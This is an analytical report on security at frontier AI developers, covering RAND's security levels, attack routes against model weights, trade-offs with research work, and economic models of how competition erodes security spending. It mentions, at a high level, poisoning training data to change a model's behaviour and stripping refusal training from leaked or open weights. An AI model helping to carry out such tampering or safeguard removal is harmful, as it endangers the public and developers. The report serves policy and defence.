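# Competitive pressure and security at frontier AI developers, and the case for independent verification

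## What frontier developers need to protect and how security is graded

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Criminals, rival companies and foreign governments may want what these companies hold, and security means protecting it against theft, tampering and misuse by insiders. Good security takes money, staff and time. A company that fears losing its lead may spend less on it than the public would want, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the company (an externality, in economic terms). Researchers, former officials and some developers have therefore called for stricter requirements and outside checks. How serious the problem is depends partly on what could be stolen and what it costs to protect.

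### What an attacker could take or alter

The most important asset to protect is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND, focuses on them because they are the product of everything expensive in a model's development: computing power, data and improvements in training methods. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs but still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the model's structure before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

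Size works in the defender's favour. Frontier weights already took up terabytes in 2024, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block.

Most of the other assets are harder to confine. A single engineer can remember an architecture, and many researchers and engineers need to know it. Training data often comes from the public web or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive access to it. Tampering with data is at least as much of a concern as theft, because an attacker who adds poisoned examples to a training set can change how the finished model behaves. Source code is exposed to both risks, since a thief can learn the methods in it and an intruder can plant a flaw in it.

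Algorithmic secrets are the methods and design know-how that let a developer get more out of the same hardware. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival that stole two years of progress could build an equivalent model with about an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. These secrets are held in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and can leak in a conversation at a conference. Experts consulted for the paper rated routes like this that rely on people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

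RAND's study covers the security of a model's weights during training, research and internal use, as well as after customers can access the model. A theft months before launch could do more harm than one afterwards, because the model may be stronger than anything on the market and its safeguards may be unfinished.

RAND's 2024 grades cover only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. A developer with a high grade could still lose its methods, or have an intruder alter its training data.

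### Why stolen weights differ from an ordinary data breach

After an ordinary breach, a company can make the stolen file much less valuable by resetting passwords and cancelling cards, but it cannot disable a stolen copy of a model's weights. Leaked medical records can't be recalled either, but stolen weights also give the thief a working product, which he can use or pass to others for as long as he has hardware.

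He can also use it without the developer's safeguards. Customers normally reach a model through the developer's servers, where the developer can screen requests, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Those controls stay on the servers. The model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but further training can remove it. The best evidence comes from models whose developers deliberately published the weights, giving users the same sort of file a thief would hold. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, points to thousands of versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face from which users have stripped every safeguard. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. Removing the safeguards takes little expertise or money.

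RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

A developer that publishes its weights gains nothing by guarding particular copies of them, and RAND left such models out of its study. The developer still has plenty to protect:

- Models that it has not published yet. A theft would take the decision to publish out of its hands. Before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to perform malicious tasks, to see how dangerous it could become, and nobody would want those test versions to escape.
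- Its algorithmic secrets, its code and whatever training data it does not share.
- The integrity of the files that everyone downloads. If an attacker swaps in an altered copy at the source, it spreads to every user.

### RAND's five attackers and five levels

Calling a developer "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class can do everything that the weaker ones can. RAND then defined a matching security level (SL) for each class, with each level including the ones below it, and a benchmark listing the minimum measures that experts thought were needed to reach that level.

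| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor login, a log of who accessed the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights on servers only, hardware login keys, an outside penetration test |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two-person approval, an insider threat programme |
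| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, encryption of weights while in use |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for weight storage, very few permitted suppliers |

The scale includes insiders as attackers only from SL3, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2, and it includes states from SL4. States hold stocks of zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about, so RAND assumes that some defences will fail and asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND also words its definitions more cautiously at higher levels, saying that an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be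 claimed" to thwart most of its attackers.

Behind the levels stands a catalogue of 38 attack vectors, meaning routes by which someone could get at the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for instance through a flaw that the victim has not patched
- compromising credentials, as when a caller talks an employee out of a password
- undermining the access control system, for example with a backdoor in an encryption method
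- bypassing the main defences, perhaps by finding a forgotten and less secure copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, such as training an imitation on the model's answers
- indirect access to data or networks, including reading the signals that equipment gives off
- physical access, from a planted device to an armed break-in or a military takeover
- supply chain attacks through vendors, hardware or borrowed code
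- human intelligence: bribery, extortion, or an agent among the job applicants

Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. RAND found real-world examples of the vast majority of these attack routes, and some are cheap. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180.

An attack's chance of success depends heavily on the attacker. RAND (2024) said in its press release for the study that an amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, and the most sophisticated state more than 80 percent. These figures are for a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, so repeated attempts would raise them. An attack counts as a success even if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights. Eight of the 38 attack vectors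 look infeasible for any attacker below the state-level classes.

All of this rests on expert judgement, which becomes less reliable as the attackers get stronger. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed over minor details of SL3. They disagreed on basic questions about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

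### The SL3 standard and what it costs researchers

RAND presented its 2024 benchmarks as guidelines, not as a complete standard or compliance regime. An outside assessor needs more definite requirements to check against. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, proposes a standardised framework of 262 controls for that level. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible and are intended to defend against organised criminals and insiders. RAND expects that a developer could implement them in stages within six to twelve months.

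That estimate deserves some caution. In May 2024 RAND said that none of the measures on a shorter priority list was in wide use and that all were feasible within a year. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (December 2026) relayed assessments that put both companies at or below SL3. Either the work is harder than it looks from outside or the companies have had other priorities.

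RAND's 2024 benchmark for the same level includes a cap on outgoing data, which shows how such controls affect daily work. Approved researchers may run any code they like on the machine that holds the weights, but each can take out only a fixed amount of data, say one gigabyte a month. At that rate, a lone insider would need more than eighty years to steal a one-terabyte model. The real margin is thinner because a thief could store each weight in fewer bits or take only part of the model. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful portion is a tenth of the full size or less. At a tenth, a lone insider would need about eight years, and fifty accounts used together (the ceiling that RAND suggests) would take two months.

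The cap on output conflicts with some of the tools researchers use. Popular software for debugging and for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, gives its users full access to the weights, and RAND acknowledges that such workflows do not meet its SL3 benchmark. The experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they need not get in the way of legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to that work.

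Another control limits how many people can access the weights. RAND suggests at most 100 with capped access, 50 with direct access on an isolated network and 20 who can make copies. A shorter list gives an attacker fewer people to bribe, threaten or trick, but it also means most of a large research staff has to work through narrower interfaces. Some experts wanted the number in the low tens, while others saw no need for a drastic cut.

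Changes to sensitive code require two-person approval, with no way to force a change through. This stops a single disgruntled employee, or an outsider with one stolen account, from quietly introducing a vulnerability, but an engineer with an urgent fix has to find a colleague first. RAND adds a review by security staff before any sensitive action, which gives them a chance to stop a theft in progress. It warns that this review may cause a significant delay.

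A recent delay at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much time security work can take. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed pre-training of its next model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Chief executive Dario Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. Security accounts for only part of the delay, which was also for work on alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour fit human values.

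RAND thought that well-designed interfaces would ease much of the conflict between security and productivity, because fewer people would need raw access to model weights. Engineering can do less to ease that conflict for algorithmic secrets, because a company can lock weights in a server room and still let its staff talk freely, but protecting ideas requires limiting what staff tell each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their central principle, which means that each employee knows only part of the whole. On their five-level scale for protecting algorithmic secrets, the two lowest levels impose little burden, but the two highest may involve shielded facilities, government-grade vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

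### Whether anyone can reach SL5

In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not possible at the time. It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its SL5 benchmark requires keeping weights on a network with no outside connection, supervising every visitor, and providing protection equivalent to what the US government gives its Top Secret compartmented information. The copy that serves customers has to stay reachable, so RAND recommended developing a new kind of sealed hardware module that would run a model through a narrow interface.

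The module still had to be developed in 2026, when *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a tamper-proof device for weights eighth among the most important projects in the field. The paper drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. The target has become clearer. In May, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a first version of a standard for the level, intended to allow for researchers' productivity and regular updates.

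RAND also expected that a developer would probably need help from the national security community, partly because that community knows about attacks that companies don't. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a company that plans its defences from published cases will underestimate its opponents. Gekker and colleagues list what a government could supply: classified intelligence about threats, public money for measures that no single company can justify commercially, and vetting of personnel. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official quoted in Free Press Journal, also wants developers to have classified threat assessments. She expects that isolating networks, tightening supply chains and restricting staff access will slow development.

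A company that falls short of SL5 may be unable to reach it alone, so the shortfall doesn't by itself show that competition has made the company careless. SL3 is a fairer test, since RAND considers a developer able to reach it alone within a year.

### Who checks, and what they check

A developer's claim to have reached SL3 can rest on self-attestation, a customer check or third-party verification. In self-attestation, the developer signs a statement that it meets the requirement. This costs little, and the developer knows its systems best, but outsiders learn only what it chooses to tell them. A customer check goes further, because a bank or government agency asks questions or inspects before it signs a contract. Customers have bargaining power, but they mostly care about their own data and uninterrupted service, and a theft of weights could hurt other people without affecting any customer.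 Third-party verification is done by a body that neither belongs to the developer nor buys from it.

At SL1 in RAND's 2024 benchmarks, the developer's own security team looks for flaws once a year. At SL2, the developer also reviews the security of its suppliers, and an accredited outside organisation tests the system before it can be considered secure.

Verification does little by itself. In a study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security rules, RAND names it as one of four elements that a working regime needs, along with capable institutions, clear requirements and means of enforcement. Verification methods for AI are still at an early stage. Gekker and colleagues rank protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among their priorities. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells such audits and, as the paper discloses, could profit from the recommendation.

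Verifying a company's security also differs from evaluating a model's behaviour, although people often ask for both together. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems to assess models' capabilities and the companies' safety measures. An evaluator of behaviour gives the model tasks and studies what it does, such as whether it helps with a cyberattack or deceives its user. A security auditor reads access lists and logs, tries to break in, and works out who could steal a copy of the model, perhaps without ever prompting it. A dangerous model may therefore be well protected, so the two assessments can reach different results about the same model.

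Behavioural testing and security auditing depend on each other. A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules for which safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable. Under such a policy, the results of behavioural tests help decide how much security a model needs. Those results hold only if the weights have not changed since the test, and a security auditor has to establish that they haven't.

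## How competition changes a company's incentive to spend on security

RAND thinks a frontier developer could reach SL3 in six to twelve months. Whether a company makes the effort depends partly on what it gains for the money and time. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, an early paper on the economics of security, Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives are at least as much to blame for poor security as a lack of technical measures. Competition may create such an incentive, although there are also economic reasons to expect it to encourage spending on security.

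### What a company would spend if it had no rivals

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, published the standard model of security spending in 2002. A company would lose L dollars if an attacker got hold of certain information. If it spends nothing on extra protection, this happens with probability v. If it spends z dollars, the probability falls to S(z). Gordon and Loeb assume diminishing returns, so every extra dollar lowers the risk, but by less than the dollar before it. The company chooses z to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

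S(z) × L + z

A company should stop spending on security when one more dollar would prevent only one more dollar of expected loss. Further spending would cost more than it saves, so even a careful company leaves some risk in place. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of curve relating spending to the probability of a breach, the best spending never exceeds about 37 percent of the loss the company would expect if it did nothing. Later writers found other curves for which the best spending is higher, so this ceiling holds only under particular assumptions.

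L covers only the company's own loss. In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with Lei Zhou, kept the same formula but added the harm a breach does to outsiders to L. This makes each dollar of security worth more, so the best level of spending for society is higher than the best level for the company. They put the upper limit on this extra spending at about 37 percent of the expected harm to outsiders. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) applies the same reasoning to American business in general, and warns that externalities may make it rational for companies to spend too little.

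Neither version of the model includes competitors. In both, security costs only money, so a company that spends more on it doesn't fall behind. Frontier developers also lose time, because people and computers assigned to security aren't building the next AI model, and controls such as two-person approval slow down everyone else.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented and describe no real company. Suppose that a developer which spends z million dollars on security faces a breach probability of

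0.4 / (0.01z + 1)

This curve belongs to one of Gordon and Loeb's two families. With no security spending, the risk of a breach is 40 percent. The first $100 million halves it to 20 percent, and another $200 million halves it again to 10 percent. A breach costs the developer $10 billion.

To account for competition, let c be how much value, in dollars, the developer's lead over its rivals loses for each dollar it spends on security. The developer now minimises its expected loss plus (1 + c)z, where c is 0 if the spending doesn't affect its lead. If c is 3, each dollar spent on security also reduces the value of the lead by $3.

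| Harm the developer counts | c | Best spending | Breach risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own loss of $10 billion | 0 | $532 million | 6.3% |
| Its own loss of $10 billion | 3 | $216 million | 12.6% |
| Its own loss and $90 billion of harm to outsiders | 3 | $900 million | 4% |
| Its own loss and $90 billion of harm to outsiders | 0 | $1.9 billion | 2% |

The race cuts the developer's spending by more than half and doubles the breach risk. But even without a race, the developer would spend only $532 million, little more than a quarter of the $1.9 billion that would be best once effects on outsiders are counted. The $1.9 billion figure sets c to 0 because one developer's lost lead is another's gain, which is not in itself a loss to the public.

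How much of the shortfall is due to competition depends on which cause is removed first. The gap in breach risk between the second row and the last is 10.6 percentage points. Ending the race first closes 6.3 of those points. Making the developer count outside harm first closes 8.6, which leaves 2 that ending the race would close. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other, so no single percentage measures the contribution of either.

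The same difficulty arises in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which uses a larger model. The model covers how fast AI companies develop their systems, but not how well they guard them. Three companies divide their computing power between research and other uses. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three, but each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and each has a better chance of a commercial prize if it arrives early. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the month removes about 33 times as much danger as a common rule would require. The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and 6 percent under the common rule. Removing the contest for the prize first closes about 91 percent of that gap, but if the companies first count all the danger they add, the contest explains only 39 percent. These percentages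 depend on assumed inputs, including the 75 percent, and are not forecasts. The model's structure, in which a company ignores some of the harm it risks and is rewarded for being early, is the part that applies to security.

### Where the pressure to cut corners comes from

The invented example takes c as given, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives the competitive pressure from the race itself. Its model is about precautions against an AI disaster, not theft, but a team faces a similar choice between taking care and finishing first.

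In this model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's chance of success equals its safety level. If it fails, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. If it succeeds, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

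Suppose first that nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. A team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. Against this, the team has added ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are 1 in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at

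s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two hostile teams (e = 1) and μ = 2, both choose complete safety. A third team brings the risk of disaster to 33 percent, and five teams bring it to 60 percent. Halving the enmity among the five cuts it to 20 percent. In Gan's model, too, a more crowded race is more dangerous: the catastrophe probability is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

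Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that giving teams more information can increase the risk of disaster. For the same two hostile teams with μ = 2, the risk is zero when neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If each team learns its own capability, the risk rises to 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have a chance of winning. If each also learns its rival's capability, the risk is 42 percent. The stronger team still wins, but it now sets its safety level by the size of its lead. It can be careful when the lead is comfortable, but it drops nearly all its precautions when the rival is close behind.

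In the model, risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's strength, including their own. Which of the other two conditions is safer depends on the parameters. When enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, teams that know every team's strength are safer than teams that know only their own. For example, with two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.4, the risk is 73 percent when teams know every team's strength and 82 percent when they know only their own.

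Each team in this model makes one choice and cannot revise it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while watching each other, and it reaches a different conclusion about secrecy. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking away more tempting and mutual restraint harder to sustain. The conclusions differ because teams in the one-shot model use information to learn how vulnerable they are before committing, while firms in the continuous model use it to respond to a rival's move, and the prospect of a response discourages that move.

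Real developers release models repeatedly and react to each other, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setting. But in both theoretical models, the information is about capability. Developers could learn how well their rivals protect their weights without learning how capable the rivals' AI models are, and this would not necessarily have the effect that worried Armstrong and colleagues.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that fear of a shared disaster can slow profit-seeking firms even without government rules. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is moderate, the firms may either race or hold back, and when it is high, holding back is the only stable outcome. This is only partly reassuring about security, because a disaster in their model ends both firms' profits, while a theft from one developer may leave its competitors unharmed or even in a stronger position.

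*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence on the effect of falling behind. Participants played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Players who lagged chose the unsafe option more often, and players also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. Their general appetite for risk did not explain the pattern. This fits the prediction that weak teams gamble, though playing a game is very different from setting a security budget as a company board.

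### Why companies may cut security that they would rather keep

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, treated security as part of responsible development, along with safety and social impact. They argued that customers, liability law and regulation usually give companies reason to take care with their products, but that all three pressures were weaker for AI. Buyers can't judge a complex model, and much of the harm may fall on people who aren't customers. A catastrophe could cost more than a company is able to pay, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against the worst harms. Regulators may know too little to set good rules.

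Competition weakens the incentive further. When one company cuts its precautions to move faster, its rivals fall behind and cut theirs to catch up. They may all end up in the same relative positions as before, but with riskier systems. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each expects to gain by not cooperating.

In the invented example, the race can leave the companies themselves worse off. Suppose that all the rivals are identical and each spends $216 million on security. Each then faces an expected loss of $1.26 billion on top of its spending, or $1.48 billion in all. If each had spent $532 million, its total would have been $1.16 billion. The race therefore costs each company about $316 million without giving any of them a lead. Yet if only one company raised its spending to $532 million, it would fall behind.

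Askell and colleagues describe cooperation as a bet on what others will do. A company compares the value of taking care with the value of cutting corners, weighting each by the chance that its rivals take care. Five things make cooperation more likely:

- high trust that the others will do their part
- large gains for everyone if all of them do
- a small loss for a company that takes care while others don't
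- a small gain for a company that cuts corners while others take care
- a bad outcome for everyone if nobody takes care

A high c works against the third and fourth of these because it increases both what a company loses by acting alone and what it gains by letting others go first. Restraint by one company also benefits the public less than a rule that applies to every company. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the pace that would suit the whole industry, its rivals slow down only part of the way to that pace.

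Most of this pressure disappears if speed is worth little. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that coming second can be an advantage, since a follower can build on the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules. They describe their analysis as covering pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Amodei's remark that six weeks is a substantial delay suggests that at least one chief executive thinks being first brings such an advantage in this industry.

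They also warn against treating companies as if profit were their only motive, partly because the assumption can be self-fulfilling. Developers' managers and staff may care about the harm a theft would do, which in the example has the same effect as counting some of the $90 billion. But a company can also underinvest without deciding to, because it fails to foresee the consequences of neglect.

Other industries also reward speed. A drug company that reaches the market first can earn a great deal, yet drug makers do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have made safety failures expensive for the companies responsible, which raises the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept.

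### The case that rivalry makes developers more careful

A developer's model weights may be its most valuable property, and competition can make their theft more damaging. A company without competitors could keep selling its model after a theft, but a company in a close race could lose its lead, along with the customers and investors that the lead attracts. On this view, competition is the best security policy because no regulator could care about the weights as much as their owner does.

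In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) describe the argument that market and reputational incentives already push developers to protect their intellectual property, and that many have the money and expertise to do it without government help. They doubt that this is enough, especially against the most capable states, because developers in a race may see security as an expense that slows them down.

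In the invented example, competition can both discourage and encourage security spending. Suppose each dollar spent on security still costs the developer $3 worth of lead, but the race also raises the developer's own loss from a breach from $10 billion to $40 billion. The best level of security spending then returns to $532 million, the same as with no race. If the loss rises to $60 billion instead, the developer spends about $675 million, and competition has made it safer.

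This holds for any model of the Gordon-Loeb kind, whatever its particular curve, because the best level of spending depends on the ratio of L to 1 + c. Rivalry raises both, and spending goes up if L grows by a larger factor than 1 + c. Finding out whether rivalry raises or lowers spending therefore requires evidence about what developers actually do.

A developer's interest in protecting its own property may still not protect the public, because the developer's losses depend heavily on who steals the model. A competitor that sells a copied model in the same market takes the developer's customers, but a criminal gang or an intelligence service that uses the copy for hacking may take none. The developer's commercial loss could then be modest while outsiders suffer most of the damage. The incentive to protect intellectual property is therefore likely to be weakest in some of the cases that matter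 most to the public.

The developer's loss from a theft may also shrink with time, because the stolen model is worth less to its business once it has released a better one. The thief can still keep misusing the old model.

Rivalry may also change which security measures a company chooses, because c differs between measures. Hardware login keys cost money but take little staff time. Capping how much data researchers can take out, or requiring most of them to work through narrow interfaces, slows the research itself. A developer in a race might spend more on measures like login keys and put off those that slow research. Its security budget could then grow without reducing an insider's chance of stealing the weights, so a large budget is weak evidence of good protection.

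Even when the two effects of rivalry cancel out, a developer doesn't count the harm to outsiders when deciding how much to spend. The developer with a $40 billion loss spends $532 million, far below $1.9 billion. With c at 3, its own loss would have to reach $400 billion for self-interest alone to raise its spending to $1.9 billion.

### Buyers and rivals cannot reward what they cannot see

Customers might make up some of the difference by paying more for a model from a well-protected company, but only if they know which companies are well protected. Used-car buyers who can't tell good cars from bad offer an average price. Owners of good cars find that too low and drop out, which lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale, a process economists call adverse selection. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) see the same danger among frontier developers,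 because responsible companies pay more for their precautions while less cautious ones can make similar claims at lower cost.

Security is unusually hard to judge from outside. Customers who use a model every day learn a good deal about its quality, but not who could copy it. A record without breaches doesn't tell outsiders much either. Suppose that the breach risks in the example are annual, and that an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be spending $532 million or $216 million. After a year without a breach, the probability that the developer is spending the higher amount rises from 50 to 52 percent. Ten years without a breach would raise it only to 67 percent, and few companies have been at the frontier that long.

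The calculation also assumes that every breach becomes known. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice the theft, and a developer that does notice has reasons not to disclose it. If managers see no breaches and credit their security when they were only lucky, they will underestimate their risk and spend too little even by their own standards.

Reliable information about security would change the incentive directly. If proving that it was secure brought a developer $3 of extra business for each dollar it spent on security, the gain would cancel a c of 3. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to work this way, by helping companies that pass to win contracts, especially with governments and regulated industries. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems or promote auditing, so they have an interest in the idea. The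 argument still holds, but the effect on the incentive is limited because customers mostly care about their own data and service.

Cooperation among rivals is also harder when they can't see each other's security. A company deciding whether to accept a slower, safer way of working needs to know whether the others have done so, and companies have little reason to trust each other's promises if they can't check them. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend opening parts of development to appropriate oversight, which raises trust and lowers the risk of being the only one to keep an agreement. They don't ask for complete openness, and a full description of a developer's defences would help attackers.

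Voluntary audits only partly solve this. Audits take money and time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones may be at a disadvantage while the public remains exposed to those with the weakest security. Whether participation spreads depends on whether a good result brings in enough business to outweigh the money and time spent, which it may not when c is high.

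### How high a common standard has to be

A rule that applies to every competitor changes c directly. If all of them have to isolate their weights and accept the same delay, none falls behind the others by doing so. Mitch and colleagues argue more generally that common security requirements can reduce the competitive disincentive to invest in security, provided that companies trust that their peers are held to them. Verification is meant to provide that trust. A company that agreed to the rule but secretly ignored it would gain the same lead as before, and competitors who suspected this would again have a reason to neglect security.

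In the example, a verified standard that applies equally to all the rivals reduces c to 0. Each company then chooses to spend $532 million on security, and breach risk falls from 12.6 to 6.3 percent. The expected harm to outsiders is still about $5.7 billion for each developer, because the companies still have no reason to count anyone else's losses. To reduce that harm further, the standard has to require more protection than the companies would choose for themselves, up to the level that $1.9 billion buys. At that level, the expected harm to outsiders falls to $1.8 billion.

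A common standard stops being in developers' own interests before it reaches that point. In the race, identical companies each bear a total cost of $1.48 billion. They are better off under any common standard that requires between $216 million and about $1.16 billion of spending, but worse off under a stricter one. A developer could therefore campaign sincerely for a common rule while opposing one strict enough to protect the public. Mitch and colleagues expect something similar of an industry-run certification scheme, whose requirements might be more lenient to avoid discouraging companies from joining.

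A standard also leaves companies free to compete on everything it doesn't cover. Gan tested a rule that makes every company put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, five times the baseline. The companies respond by raising research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, the most the rule allows. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but it would fall to about 4 percent if the companies also coordinated their pace. Gan makes the same point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits but not to a limit on speed. Similarly, a security standard could protect weights well but leave companies free to spend less on guarding their algorithmic secrets, which RAND's 2024 grades don't cover.

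The benefit also shrinks if an important competitor is exempt. If a rival in another country does not have to meet the standard, a developer that does will still lose part of its lead with every dollar it spends on security, and c no longer falls to 0.

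## How rivalry between states affects security

Most of the competitors that an American security standard can't bind are Chinese, so even with such a standard, rivalry with China would leave American developers under some pressure to cut corners. But China also has large intelligence services, which gives those developers a stronger reason to protect their technology.

### Speed against espionage

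The US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a source of national power. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and notes that AI is central to China's latest five-year plan. Some developers think similarly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a safety slowdown. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the same essay warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Someone who believes this will see delay as harmful to the country as well as the company, which makes slow and restrictive security harder to accept. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues,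 2025), argues that the benefits of being first tempt countries as well as companies to cut corners.

Espionage by rival states, by contrast, should give developers more reason to spend on security, because it makes theft more likely and so, by the logic of the commercial model, makes each dollar of protection worth more. That holds only if the money buys protection against states. SL3 measures are meant to stop criminals and insiders, and RAND expects that a developer would need government help to reach SL5. A company may therefore conclude that it cannot keep out a determined state, and budget only for protection against criminals.

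Governments can change that calculation by helping with defence or by punishing those who steal. Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank priorities for AI security by importance, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first. No company can carry out such a strategy itself, because it can't impose sanctions on a foreign intelligence service.

Because a theft can go unnoticed and a delayed launch can't, managers probably lean towards speed even when the expected losses are equal.

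### How a theft changes the race

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American developer is twelve months ahead of its closest Chinese competitor. It wants to spend six months on security work and testing before it trains its next model, which would still leave it six months ahead. Then Chinese intelligence steals its newest model, and the competitor needs two months to get it running and learn to build on it. The lead shrinks from twelve months to two, and the planned six-month delay would now put the developer four months behind.

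In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a theft could sharply raise the risk of disaster by cutting the leader's lead. If both sides know each other's strength, the leader can maintain a safety level of up to its lead divided by the enmity between them. If it took more care, the follower would do better by taking slightly less care and winning. When enmity is at its maximum of 1, a lead of 0.8 on the model's scale allows a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent risk of disaster. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.2, the risk rises to 80 percent.

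The risk of theft also reduces what the leader can expect to gain from further investment. Say the next model costs $10 billion to build. It will earn $4 billion from customers whether or not anyone steals it, and being the only country to have it is worth another $20 billion. With no risk of theft, the model is worth $24 billion. A 50 percent chance of theft lowers its expected value to $14 billion.

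Stealing a rival's model weights doesn't make a state its equal. The thief still lacks the methods for training the next model, unless it steals those too. According to Brundage's chapter, other states would also need enough computing power to adapt and run what they had stolen. A leader with far more chips could pull ahead again, though it would have to act quickly.

### The argument that weak security calms a race

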